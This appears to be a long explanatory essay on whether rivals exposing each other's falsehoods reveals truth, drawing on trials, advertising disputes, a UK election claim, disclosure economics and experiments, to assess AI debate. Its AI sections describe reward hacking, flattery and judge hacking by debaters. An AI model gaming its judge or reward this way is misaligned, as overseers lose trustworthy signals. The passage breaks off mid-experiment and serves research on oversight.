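# Does adversarial scrutiny between rivals surface the truth, and what does the answer imply for AI debate?

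## What does it mean for rivals to expose each other's falsehoods?

In adversarial scrutiny, someone who benefits if a claim fails can attack it in front of whoever has to decide. Courts depend on it, and so, less formally, do advertising and elections. Opposing lawyers challenge each other's statements before a judge, competing firms before customers, and rival parties before voters. Since 2018, AI researchers have tried to use the same approach to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides who is right. The method relies on an old hope that rivalry brings out the truth, so it matters how far that hope holds among people.

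John Milton gave this hope its most quoted form in 1644, when he asked, in a pamphlet against the licensing of books, who ever knew truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". Nearly three centuries later, the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of truth is a thought's power to win acceptance in the competition of the market. *Marketplace of Ideas*, a reference article, distinguishes the two claims. Milton's question implies that truth wins, whereas Holmes claimed only that competition tests it best, without promising that truth always or even usually wins. A procedure could let many falsehoods through and still meet Holmes's standard, provided the alternatives let through more.

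The legal adversary system is the most elaborate form of scrutiny between rivals. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman, 1998) describes it as a system that presents conflicting views of fact and law to an impartial and fairly passive arbiter, who decides which side wins what. In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court majority wrote that American criminal trials rest on the premise that partisan argument on both sides gives the best chance of convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent.

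The best-known tool is cross-examination, in which a lawyer questions the other side's witness. At Herring's trial the main witness, Allen Braxton, testified that Herring had tried to rob him with a knife. The defence lawyer compared this testimony with Braxton's earlier sworn statements. Braxton said at trial that Herring swung the blade once, but in his complaint from the day after the alleged crime it was "a couple of times". He also said at trial that Herring asked for money in a "soft" voice, but he had told the grand jury that the request was "kind of loud". These inconsistencies don't prove that Braxton lied, but they gave the court a reason to doubt him.

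The legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but *False Accuracy in Criminal Trials*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that witnesses under cross-examination rarely correct themselves or confess, except in films. A good lawyer can still discredit testimony, but the result then depends on how the judge or jury interprets it.

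Rival sellers watch each other in much the same way. In January 2025 AT&T complained to the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertising, about two T-Mobile commercials promising that customers would "save on every plan vs. the other big guys". As BBB National Programs reported in *National Advertising Division Recommends T-Mobile Discontinue "Save On Every Plan"* (2025), T-Mobile had added the cost of the streaming services bundled with its own plans to AT&T's and Verizon's prices. Without that adjustment, some T-Mobile plans cost more than comparable plans from its rivals. The Division recommended that T-Mobile drop the claim, and T-Mobile disagreed but said it would comply. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), competitors brought 106 of the 143 cases in its table of outcomes for the year, and consumers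 brought none.

The political example is messier, and no judge presided over it. In a televised debate on 4 June 2024, Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, said that "independent Treasury officials have costed Labour's policies" and arrived at a £2,000 tax rise. The fact-checkers at Full Fact found the figure unreliable in *Office for Statistics Regulation criticises Conservatives over '£2,000 tax rise' claim*. Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, called the claim "absolute garbage", and his party had evidence against it. The Treasury's senior official had written to Labour's Darren Jones that civil servants took no part in calculating the total, and that the £38 billion behind it included costs they had not supplied. BBC News published the wording in *Top official's letter casts doubt on Tory tax claim* (2024).

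The statistics regulator also objected that listeners would not know the £2,000 was a total over four years, which is about £500 a year (LBC, 2024). But it declined to say whether the number was accurate, because its remit covers only official statistics (*OSR highlights the importance of transparency in election claims*). The Conservatives kept repeating the claim (ITV News, *Labour and Tories clash over £2,000 tax claim*, 2024). Two days after the debate, their chairman complained to the UK Statistics Authority about Labour's figures for Conservative plans. The Authority's chair replied that many of the same principles applied to Labour's claim too (Chote, *Letter from Sir Robert Chote to Rt Hon Richard Holden*, 2024).

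### Finding, gaining and being believed

For rivalry to remove a falsehood, a rival must find it, must gain by exposing it, and must be believed.

The T-Mobile commercials could have stayed on the air if any one of three conditions had been missing. First, AT&T could find the problem because phone companies publish their prices and anyone can redo the sum. If the boast had concerned unpublished tests of T-Mobile's network, AT&T might have suspected something but been unable to prove it. Second, AT&T stood to win customers by complaining. If it had padded its own price comparisons in the same way, a complaint would have invited one in return, and AT&T might have done better to keep quiet. Third, there was a body whose ruling T-Mobile would accept. AT&T's word alone might not have persuaded customers who expect one phone company to criticize another.

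Whether rivals can expose each other's falsehoods depends largely on whether the claims are verifiable, meaning that the audience, or someone it trusts, can check them. For example, an audience can check a published price but mostly can't check a private intention. Verifiability helps a rival find an error and convince others of it.

Exposing a rival's falsehoods can be valuable enough for a company to build an advertising campaign around it. AT&T (2025) announced in October that it was suing the National Advertising Division for the right to run advertisements about T-Mobile's record, which by AT&T's count included at least 16 adverse decisions in four years. The Division had demanded that AT&T stop the campaign, but it withdrew the demand that December, as PhoneArena reported in *AT&T just won a major advertising battle* (2025). AT&T said it was standing up for consumers, but its motive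 hardly matters to the argument, which relies on self-interest to give rivals a reason to expose each other.

A rival can also find an error and try to expose it, but be denied the chance. Besides the changes in Braxton's story, Herring's lawyer could point to a conflict between Braxton's testimony and a police officer's. Braxton testified that he and the officer were together when they came across Herring at about 6:45 in the evening. The officer testified that he and Braxton had separated at about 6:30, and that he next saw Braxton and Herring an hour later. The lawyer asked to address the court on the facts, but the trial judge refused to hear any closing argument and immediately convicted Herring. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the judgment, reasoning that a closing argument will sometimes correct a premature misjudgment and that no judge can know in advance when it will.

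### Why anyone would want AI systems to argue

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding outputs that a judge prefers. In training by human feedback, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. In training by AI feedback, a language model judges the outputs instead of people. Both methods assume that the judge can tell good work from bad.

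That assumption weakens as the models improve. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones, training will teach a model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit systematic errors in the reward, so its score goes up but the behaviour its developers wanted does not improve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) listed flattery and bragging among their examples in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They noted that the problem is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges, a situation developers expect to face more and more.

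Scalable oversight methods let weaker supervisors check the work of more capable AI systems. The alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the task as working out how to reward the right behaviour in superhuman systems when people often cannot efficiently judge that behaviour or even a justification for it.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe that judging is often easier than doing. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still recognise one. For harder work even judging fails, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. They therefore propose that a second system point out the flaw. If the second system is mistaken, the first can say so, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can assess unaided.

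In their game, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which debater said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the process with a choice of holiday. Asked where to go, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. A debater who switches to another answer halfway through, such as Hawaii, loses.

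That single line is supposed to represent all the lines the debaters could have followed. Irving and colleagues compared debate to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's opening move was good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score. If both debaters are strong, each will direct the debate to the weakest point in the other's argument, and the judge need only assess the exchange about that point.

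The argument then depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth persuasively. They offered some theory to support the claim, including a proof about idealised debaters, but said that whether it holds in any particular setting has to be tested empirically.

The original proposal for AI debate is a way of training models, though people often picture it as a way of using finished ones, in which two models argue and a person reads the transcript. The two debaters are copies of a system that learns by playing against itself, much as the strongest Go programs did, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate. The hope is that it will answer honestly because dishonest answers kept losing during training.

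### What the design settles, and what it leaves open

Under a zero-sum reward, an AI debater always gains when the judge turns against its opponent. Unlike human rivals, it has no customers to offend and no similar misconduct of its own to hide.

To expose a falsehood, the opponent must be skilled enough to spot it, which is why the proposal pits equals against each other. The judge must also recognise a good refutation. The premise about lies and refutations depends on both abilities, so it can fail if either is lacking.

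Irving and colleagues worried particularly about the judge, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no reply that would change the judge's mind. They suggested taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or at least learning which questions people judge badly. They also saw that debaters need a way to show the judge real evidence, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. When material is too long for the judge to read in full, debaters may show small pieces of it, such as part of a web page, but only if they cannot fake the pieces.

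Another problem is that debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge and only indirectly for being right. A debater gets the same reward for talking the judge out of a true answer as for exposing a false one. Judge hacking is winning by exploiting the judge's systematic errors. If a judge overrates long criticisms, for instance, a debater can learn to write long criticisms.

The strength of that temptation depends partly on the roles. Debaters in the 2018 game never have to lie because, unlike opposing lawyers, they choose what to argue and may both give the same answer. Many later designs use a proposer, which gives an answer, and a critic, which assesses or attacks it. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both parts before a weaker judge that stayed fixed during training. They asked the judge for its verdict eight times and rewarded each role in proportion to its votes,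 so a proposer with six votes received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Under this scheme, a critic facing a correct answer is rewarded only for votes that wrongly reject it. In one version, the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions but did not change the rewards.

To find out whether opposition helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst case of training by human feedback. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge did not know when. They allowed the consultant twice as much text per turn as a debater, so that the judge had the same amount to read in each round. The two setups still differ by design, because the judge always hears an argument for the right answer in their debates but only half the time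 in consultancy.

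## When should competition force the truth out, in theory?

Researchers compare debate with consultancy to learn what an opponent adds to a single speaker who has a stake in the outcome. Economists have asked the same question about sellers, lobbyists and litigants since around 1980. One of their earliest answers was that an opponent may add nothing, because under the right conditions a seller with no rival will reveal everything, including facts that lower the price.

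### How silence becomes bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can tell from the box's size that it holds at most 100 apples. The seller may leave the label vague or blank but can't print anything false. If the label reads "at least six", buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

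Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, studied a game in which one player learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and either shows it to the other player or stays silent. Suppose the number is a product's quality, with all five values equally likely. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth, so the seller wants their estimate to be as high as possible.

Suppose that at first every seller stays silent. Buyers estimate 3, the average. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would get more by showing their number, so they show it. The sellers who are still silent must have a 1, 2 or 3, so buyers lower their estimate to 2. A seller with a 3 now gains by showing it. That leaves sellers with a 1 or a 2, so buyers estimate 1.5, and sellers with a 2 show their number. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show theirs, so buyers infer that any seller who stays silent has a 1. Economists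 call this chain of inference unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman holds several pieces of data and may withhold any of them but not misstate them. In equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The salesman can always show everything, so the buyer's estimate is never lower than the full data would justify. But a rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average. If some salesmen got an estimate above the truth by withholding data, others would get one below it, and they would have shown their data instead. Therefore, no salesman gains by withholding data in equilibrium.

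In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, an attitude Milgrom described as "extreme skepticism". Full disclosure depends on this skepticism. If buyers instead always treat silence as a sign of average quality, they estimate 3 for every silent seller. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 still speak up, and a seller with a 3 gains nothing either way, but a seller with a 1 or a 2 gains by keeping quiet because buyers will pay for a 3.

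This can happen even when only some buyers are trusting. Suppose half of them assume a product is average when its seller says nothing, the other half reason correctly, and the price is the average of all their estimates. The careful buyers infer that a silent seller has a 1 or a 2, so they estimate 1.5, while the trusting buyers estimate 3. The price is then 2.25, so a seller with a 2 says nothing.

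Real sellers often do keep quiet. Jin and colleagues note that many restaurants posted their hygiene grades only when required to, and that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well. Sellers may keep quiet because customers are too trusting of silence, as receivers were in Jin and colleagues' experiment, or because disclosure can be costly or legally risky.

Grossman limited the argument to certain kinds of claims. A diamond's weight qualifies, because a third party can weigh the stone and the seller can promise a refund if it weighs less than promised. "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" does not qualify, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. A doctor could describe a contribution to ulcer research precisely, but a patient might need years of medical training to understand the description.

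Sometimes a seller can overcome this with a warranty. Buyers can't easily check how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can tell when it breaks down. Grossman showed that if the chance of a breakdown depends only on quality, buyers can treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them. The seller then offers the full warranty, so buyers no longer bear the risk of poor quality.

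Milgrom's proof also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and has enough time and attention to take in everything he reports. In a second version of the model, the salesman has many independent facts but the buyer can absorb only a few, so the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A sceptical buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst fact shown, but never learns what they are.

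### What an opponent adds

Unravelling demands a lot of the audience, but competition between informed parties can reduce those demands. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the conventional wisdom that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and knows both the subject and what the parties want. If the decision-maker lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition generally isn't enough by itself. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for some or even all of what the decision-maker lacks.

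A hypothetical lawsuit shows why opposition helps. One person is suing another for a loss, measured on the same scale from 1 to 5. The claimant wants the judge to think the loss is large, and the defendant wants the judge to think it is small. Both know the true figure and can prove it. The judge is naive, in that she accepts whatever either side proves and infers nothing from silence.

If the judge starts out believing 3, the claimant gains by proving the truth when it is 4, and the defendant gains by proving it when it is 2. If the claimant produces only the most alarming receipts and pushes the judge up to 5, the defendant can gain by producing the others. Whenever the judge's belief is too high or too low, one of them has a reason and the means to correct it, so the judge ends up at the true figure without considering either side's motives.

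For competition alone to force the truth out, every mistaken belief must leave at least one of the rivals worse off than the truth would. Two firms that sell the same kind of product can fail this test even if they compete fiercely for customers. If both know that such products are worth 2 while customers believe they are worth 3, neither firm wants to correct the customers, and adding more such firms would make no difference. Sceptical customers could still take the firms' silence as a bad sign, which is why Milgrom and Roberts concluded that some settings need both competition and scepticism to bring out the truth.

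Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition helps when the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. A mistake that makes the parties worse off as a group must make at least one of them worse off, so that party has a reason to point it out.

Several other conditions must hold for the lawsuit to bring out the truth. The party hurt by an error must know the truth, so a defendant who never saw the receipts can't correct it. That party must also be able to prove the truth at a cost smaller than the gain. Both sides must be unable to forge receipts. The judge must accept proof from either side and must hear the reply before deciding, which Herring's trial judge refused to do.

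### Why two partisans can cost less than one neutral investigator

The arguments so far assume that the parties already know the facts. Usually somebody has to look for them, and an employer can't easily observe how much effort that person makes. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that this is a separate reason to set two people against each other, because it is easier to motivate two opposed investigators than one neutral one.

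To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose a minister can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for expansion and, separately, evidence for cuts. Searching for either kind takes an investigator 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability 0.3. If only one kind turns up, the minister acts on it. If both turn up, they cancel out and the programme stays as it is, as it does if neither turns up. The minister can't see how hard anyone searched, and can base investigators' pay only on the final decision.

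A neutral investigator should search both sides. The minister has to pay a bonus for a change of policy, because a bonus for no change would reward doing nothing. An investigator who searches only one side earns the bonus 30% of the time. Searching both sides raises this only to 42% (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the second search sometimes turns up evidence that cancels the first finding. The second search costs 1 unit and adds 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, to make it worthwhile. On average, the minister pays 3.5 for two searches that cost 2.

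Suppose the minister instead hires one advocate for expansion and another for cuts, and pays each only if the decision goes their way. If both search, each wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. A bonus of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, is enough to make searching worthwhile. Each advocate earns 1 on average, so the minister pays an average of 2 in total.

In general, if a search succeeds with probability p and costs c, the neutral investigator needs a bonus of c/(p(1 − 2p)) to search both sides, while each advocate needs c/(p(1 − p)) to search one. The gap widens as evidence becomes easier to find. Once p reaches one half, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to search both sides, because evidence from the second search would be at least as likely to lose the bonus as to earn it. Advocates don't have this problem because each searches only one side.

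The advantage of using advocates depends on what the minister can pay for. If the minister could reward each piece of evidence directly, a neutral investigator would search for evidence on both sides for a bonus of about 3.3 per find, and would cost no more than the two advocates. Advocates are cheaper when an employer can observe the verdict but not the quality of the work behind it.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) gives another argument for partisans. It compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who listens to two self-interested parties. Listening to the parties gives strictly better decisions, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because improving a party's information brings increasing returns, whereas improving the arbitrator's doesn't. If a party would almost certainly have evidence in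 its favour were there any, its failure to produce some is strong evidence that there is none. Shin's arbitrator can therefore do better by placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party.

### When another persuader means more information

In a more recent group of models, the parties choose which investigation to run before anyone knows the result, and they can't hide or misreport what it finds. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion. In the standard example, introduced by Kamenica and Gentzkow in 2011, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30% of whom are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

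A perfectly accurate test would give the prosecutor 30 convictions. The prosecutor can get more by choosing a less accurate test, which incriminates all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works but still convicts all 60, because each is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Half of the people convicted are innocent, even though the prosecutor told no lies and concealed no results.

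A defence lawyer with the same powers would prevent this. The defence can order the accurate test and bring convictions down to 30. The prosecutor can order it too, so the defence can't push convictions any lower. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) starts from this observation that in a zero-sum contest where either side can reveal everything, neither can end up better or worse off than under full disclosure.

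They also show that the truth nearly always comes out in every equilibrium. If some doubt remained, at least one side could do better than under full disclosure by choosing a more revealing investigation that tipped enough of the doubtful cases its way. Neither side can do better than that in equilibrium, so no such doubt can remain. A contest that doesn't look zero-sum can still be treated as zero-sum when the choice is between two decisions and at least two parties want different ones.

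The exceptions are parties whose payoff rises in exact proportion to the judge's belief. On average, an investigation leaves a rational judge's belief unchanged, so such a party doesn't care how much the judge learns. Ravindran and Cui treat this as a special case that a slight change in preferences would remove.

Gentzkow and Kamenica reached a broader conclusion in 2017 that doesn't require the parties to be opposed. In their model, adding persuaders can't reduce the information that comes out. A persuader can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away, so an outcome isn't stable if a persuader would prefer a more informative one.

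*On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) sets out three assumptions behind that result. The parties all move at the same time, they don't randomise between strategies, and they can tie their investigations to one another's as closely as they like, for example by retesting the same blood sample. The paper gives examples in which dropping any one of these assumptions allows an extra persuader to reduce the total information.

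The assumption about timing matters for courtrooms and debates, where people usually speak in turn. In a seminar version of *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Norman reported that an added party does no harm if it speaks first and the others keep their order. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) found that full disclosure is possible when parties report at the same time but generally not when they report in turn.

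Hu and Sobel also questioned how much weight the favourable results deserve when the parties would all rather keep quiet. In the earlier example, two firms sell products that are worth less than customers believe. If each firm expects the other to tell customers, it gains nothing by staying silent, so it is an equilibrium for both to tell them. But both firms would be better off if neither did. Hu and Sobel show that only the equilibrium the parties like best survives after eliminating strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This objection applies less to Ravindran and Cui's result, because in a two-sided zero-sum contest no outcome is better than another for both sides.

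What each party can investigate also matters. Ravindran and Cui found that even zero-sum competition can reduce information if each side can choose from only a very limited set of investigations. Competition brings out information more reliably when each side has a single kind of trial but can repeat it as often as it likes, as a drug company can by enrolling more patients.

Competition forces out less of the truth when rivals can speak only about themselves. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each party discloses information about the quality of its own proposal, and disclosure becomes complete only as the number of parties grows without limit. In *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion*, Whitmeyer (2018) studied two sellers who face a new buyer in every period and found that they reveal less the longer they expect to compete.

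### Ignorance, expense and lies

Real parties are often ignorant, and they can seldom prove it. A seller can't easily show that no test report exists. Suppose half of the sellers in the first example have no evidence of their product's quality, and buyers can't tell which ones. A silent seller might then have no evidence or be hiding a bad number, so buyers value a silent product at about 2.6. A seller with a 3 still discloses it, but one with a 2 does better by staying silent, and unravelling stops there even though every buyer is fully rational. Sellers may also choose to stay ignorant. Jin and colleagues point out that a firm can decline to collect data on its product so that nobody can later demand the results.

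*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that, in these circumstances, adding another party doesn't change what the first party discloses if speaking and staying silent are both free. This holds whether the two have the same bias or opposite ones, because each just wants its own contribution to make the best possible impression. The judge still benefits, because the newcomer may have evidence of its own.

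This changes when proof costs money. Suppose the claimant in the lawsuit is the judge's only source, and the true loss is 4 but the judge would estimate it at 3 if the claimant stayed silent. Proving the loss gains the claimant one point and costs the equivalent of 0.8, so the claimant will prove it. If there is also a defendant, the claimant expects the defendant's evidence, or failure to produce any, to move the judge halfway to the truth anyway. Proof then gains the claimant only half a point, which is less than it costs, so the claimant doesn't offer it.

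When concealment is costly, the effect reverses, and an opponent makes disclosure more likely. Suppose the true loss is 2, so that silence gains the claimant 1 point, and hiding the records carries a risk equivalent to 0.8 points. A claimant with no opponent hides them. If a defendant is likely to undo half the gain, hiding them is no longer worth the risk. As an example of such a cost, Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that US regulators imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

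A judge always gains from an additional party when hiding evidence is costly. But when producing evidence is costly, each party may leave the work to the other, and Kartik and colleagues show that the judge can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. Evidence costs something to produce in most real disputes, so adding an opponent could do harm in them.

All these models rule out lying. Without that rule, and with no way to check, every seller would claim a 5, even one with a 1, and buyers would learn nothing from the claim. Kartik and colleagues also studied a middle case, in which a party can falsify its information at a cost. A judge can still tell the weaker cases apart, but the stronger ones bunch together at the top of the scale. If the judge has better information from elsewhere, a party gains less by falsifying, because that information is likely to correct the false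 impression. Parties then falsify less, and the judge can tell more of the cases apart. An informed rival can provide that information, so scrutiny may reduce falsification even before anyone exposes a particular lie.

### What the results need

No single model uses all of the following conditions, and some can replace others.

- **Opposed interests.** Whenever the audience is wrong, somebody must lose by it. Unravelling works without this, but only before a sceptical audience.
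- **Informed rivals.** The party that an error hurts must know the truth or have enough reason to go and find it. If its silence is to count as evidence, the audience must also be fairly sure that it knows.
- **Provable claims.** That party must be able to show its evidence, at a cost smaller than what it gains, to an audience that can understand it.
- **Costly lying.** Faking evidence must be impossible, or expensive enough that most parties don't try.
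- **A sceptical audience, or one that hears both sides.** An audience that assumes the worst about silence can learn the truth from one informed party. A naive audience needs to hear from opposed parties, each with a chance to answer the other.

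## Do competing advocates help people decide correctly in experiments?

In theory, a single informed seller will reveal the truth if buyers assume the worst when the seller stays silent. It is hard to tell whether buyers in real markets do this, because sellers may also stay silent to save money or avoid lawsuits. Experimenters can remove those other motives. They also know the truth, set the rewards and decide whether anyone can lie, so they can observe how an audience responds to silence and then add a rival to see what changes.

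### What people make of silence

Jin and colleagues tested the single-seller case on 324 people, mostly undergraduates, at Harvard Business School. Participants played 45 rounds of the game described earlier, in which a sender discloses a number from 1 to 5 or stays silent, and a receiver then guesses it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Reporting was free and senders could not lie, so the theory predicts that they will disclose every number above 1.

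Senders disclosed 4s and 5s more than 90% of the time and 3s more than 80% of the time, but 2s only 44.5% of the time. In the sessions without feedback, receivers who got no report guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average, so a sender with a 2 did better by keeping quiet. The earlier example in which half the buyers are trusting produces almost the same figure, 2.25. Jin and colleagues' estimates for individual receivers also suggest a mixed audience, with most people close to either fully alert or fully naive.

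At the end, the experimenters asked senders what receivers had guessed, and the senders' answers were accurate on average. Receivers were worse at predicting senders. They underestimated how often senders disclosed 2s and 3s, so they overestimated how likely a silent sender was to have a middling number.

Neither higher stakes nor experience as a sender fixed this. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. In some sessions people switched between sending and receiving. As a group, they hid low numbers when they were senders, but as receivers they failed to suspect others of doing the same.

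Feedback did help the 90 participants who learned the true number after every round. When a sender stayed silent, their average guess was 1.9, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped guessing too high. Senders in these sessions also came to disclose more 2s. But few real audiences get feedback so quickly and so often. Jin and colleagues point out that people rarely buy houses or cars, and that a diner may struggle to learn a hygiene grade that a restaurant chose not to post.

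The same error appears outside the laboratory. Film studios sometimes withhold a film from critics until its release, and they do this more often with weaker films. Jin and colleagues cite Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, who found in 2012 that audiences didn't fully infer that a withheld film was likely to be weaker.

However, audiences can learn to assume the worst. In a 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, buyers bid in auctions where sellers could hide the quality of their items. Over the course of the experiment, the items whose quality was hidden fell in both price and quality, as unravelling predicts.

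### Adding a rival when nobody can lie

*Disclosure of information under competition* (Sheth, 2019) added a second sender to almost the same game, with 173 participants at the University of Nottingham. Each sender had a separate number. The receiver guessed both numbers and named a preferred sender. The computer then picked one sender to earn money that round, with a 75% chance of picking the receiver's favourite. Participants played 30 rounds without feedback.

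| | One sender | Two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Senders with a 2 who disclosed it | 25% | 41% |
| Senders with a 3 who disclosed it | 71% | 85% |
| Senders with a 4 who disclosed it | 91% | 98% |
| Average number behind a silence | 1.85 | 1.62 |
| Receivers' average guess about it | 2.29 | 2.23 |

Competition pushed senders to disclose because receivers avoided the silent ones. In 74 of the 78 cases where one sender disclosed a 2 and the other said nothing, receivers preferred the sender who disclosed.

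Receivers earned more with two senders, but they were no more suspicious of silence. Their guesses about the hidden numbers fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The numbers that senders hid fell clearly, so the guesses became less accurate. Receivers still earned more because they faced silence less often and could choose to avoid it. When Sheth left out the benefit of choosing between senders, the remaining advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.054).

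When one sender stayed silent, receivers guessed about the same whether or not the other sender had disclosed. Sheth had expected the other sender's disclosure to make the silence more suspicious.

The result may depend on Sheth's decision to pay receivers for accuracy, which made a disclosed 2 attractive because it removed all doubt. Shoppers want quality, so those who believe that silent products average 2.23 have a reason to choose one of them over a product that discloses a 2. Competition for such shoppers would reward silence. The rivals in Sheth's experiment could also speak only about themselves, so neither could expose what the other was hiding.

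In Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), the rivals provided evidence about the same fact. The experiment followed the earlier example of the prosecutor who chooses how to investigate. A computer drew a ball from a box of three red and seven blue balls. The first sender wanted the receiver to guess red, and chose a perfect detector, a biased one or none. The biased detector reported every red ball as red, but also reported 20% of blue balls as red. The receiver saw which detector the sender chose and its result.

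Of the 197 undergraduates who took part at the University of Arizona, 92 played with one sender and 105 with two. The second sender wanted the receiver to guess blue, saw everything the first had done, and then chose from a similar set of detectors biased the other way. Receivers guessed correctly 86% of the time with one sender and 93% with two, so adding the second sender halved their error rate. A receiver who ignored the evidence and always guessed blue would be right 70% of the time.

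In theory, receivers should do even better and never be wrong, because a first sender who expects an effective reply should always choose the perfect detector. In practice, the biased detector remained the most popular choice, although first senders used it 18 percentage points less often than lone senders did. About three quarters of the extra information came from the second sender's own evidence, and only about a quarter came from the first sender being more open.

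Wu and Ye attribute this to the other players' mistakes. Opponents didn't always choose the best reply to a biased detector, and receivers didn't always follow a good reply. As a result, first senders earned as much from the biased detector as from the perfect one. An opponent deters slanted evidence only if both the opponent and the judge respond to it reliably.

An opponent may also prefer a biased detector to a perfect one. Suppose the first sender's biased detector reports red. The opponent then does best with a detector biased toward blue, because it will report blue for every blue ball and for 20% of the red ones. If the two detectors disagree, the receiver should guess blue, but will be wrong 30% of the time. Opponents in this position chose the biased detector in 56% of cases and the perfect one in 31%.

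### When rivals can lie

The benefits in these experiments depend on honest evidence. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) let the senders lie for a penalty. They divided 192 students at the University of Trento into groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round, a computer drew a whole number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero, and one member of the group had to judge whether it was positive or negative. The other two, the senders, knew the number. One earned 800 extra points if the decision-maker chose "positive", and the other if the decision-maker chose "negative". They could report any number in the range, but lost about 8.3 points for each unit between the report and the true number.

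Decision-makers were right 72.2% of the time when only one sender reported and 74.0% of the time when both did, and their earnings did not differ significantly. Total spending on false reports rose from about 86 points a round with one sender to 182 with both. Both senders and the group as a whole ended up worse off.

Accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the two reports agreed. Decision-makers were right 95% of the time when both reports were positive or both were negative, but only 49% of the time, about chance, when one was positive and the other negative. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that the senders contradicted each other in nearly half the rounds.

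When the senders agree, their reports are convincing because one of them must be speaking against their own interest. A contradiction shows that somebody is lying, but not who. A court would then ask for documents or question the witnesses. The students in Trento each reported only once, in private, so they couldn't answer each other or prove what the number was.

In principle, decision-makers could have used the cost of lying to identify the liar, by refusing to choose "positive" unless the first sender reported at least 96. Reporting 96 costs a sender more than the 800 points at stake if the number is negative but less if it is positive, so only a sender with a positive number would gain from doing it. The rule is odd, since even a sender whose number was 1 would have to report at least 96 to be believed, and the participants didn't discover it. Reports that high were rare, and decision-makers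 didn't follow any such sharp cut-off.

Competition can even make people lie more. In *Trust Me*, Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2023) studied sellers who each had one item of high or low quality and could describe it however they liked. A buyer couldn't tell the quality before paying. If a low-quality item sold, the seller earned 21 and the buyer nothing. Both earned 10 if a high-quality item sold and 5 if there was no sale.

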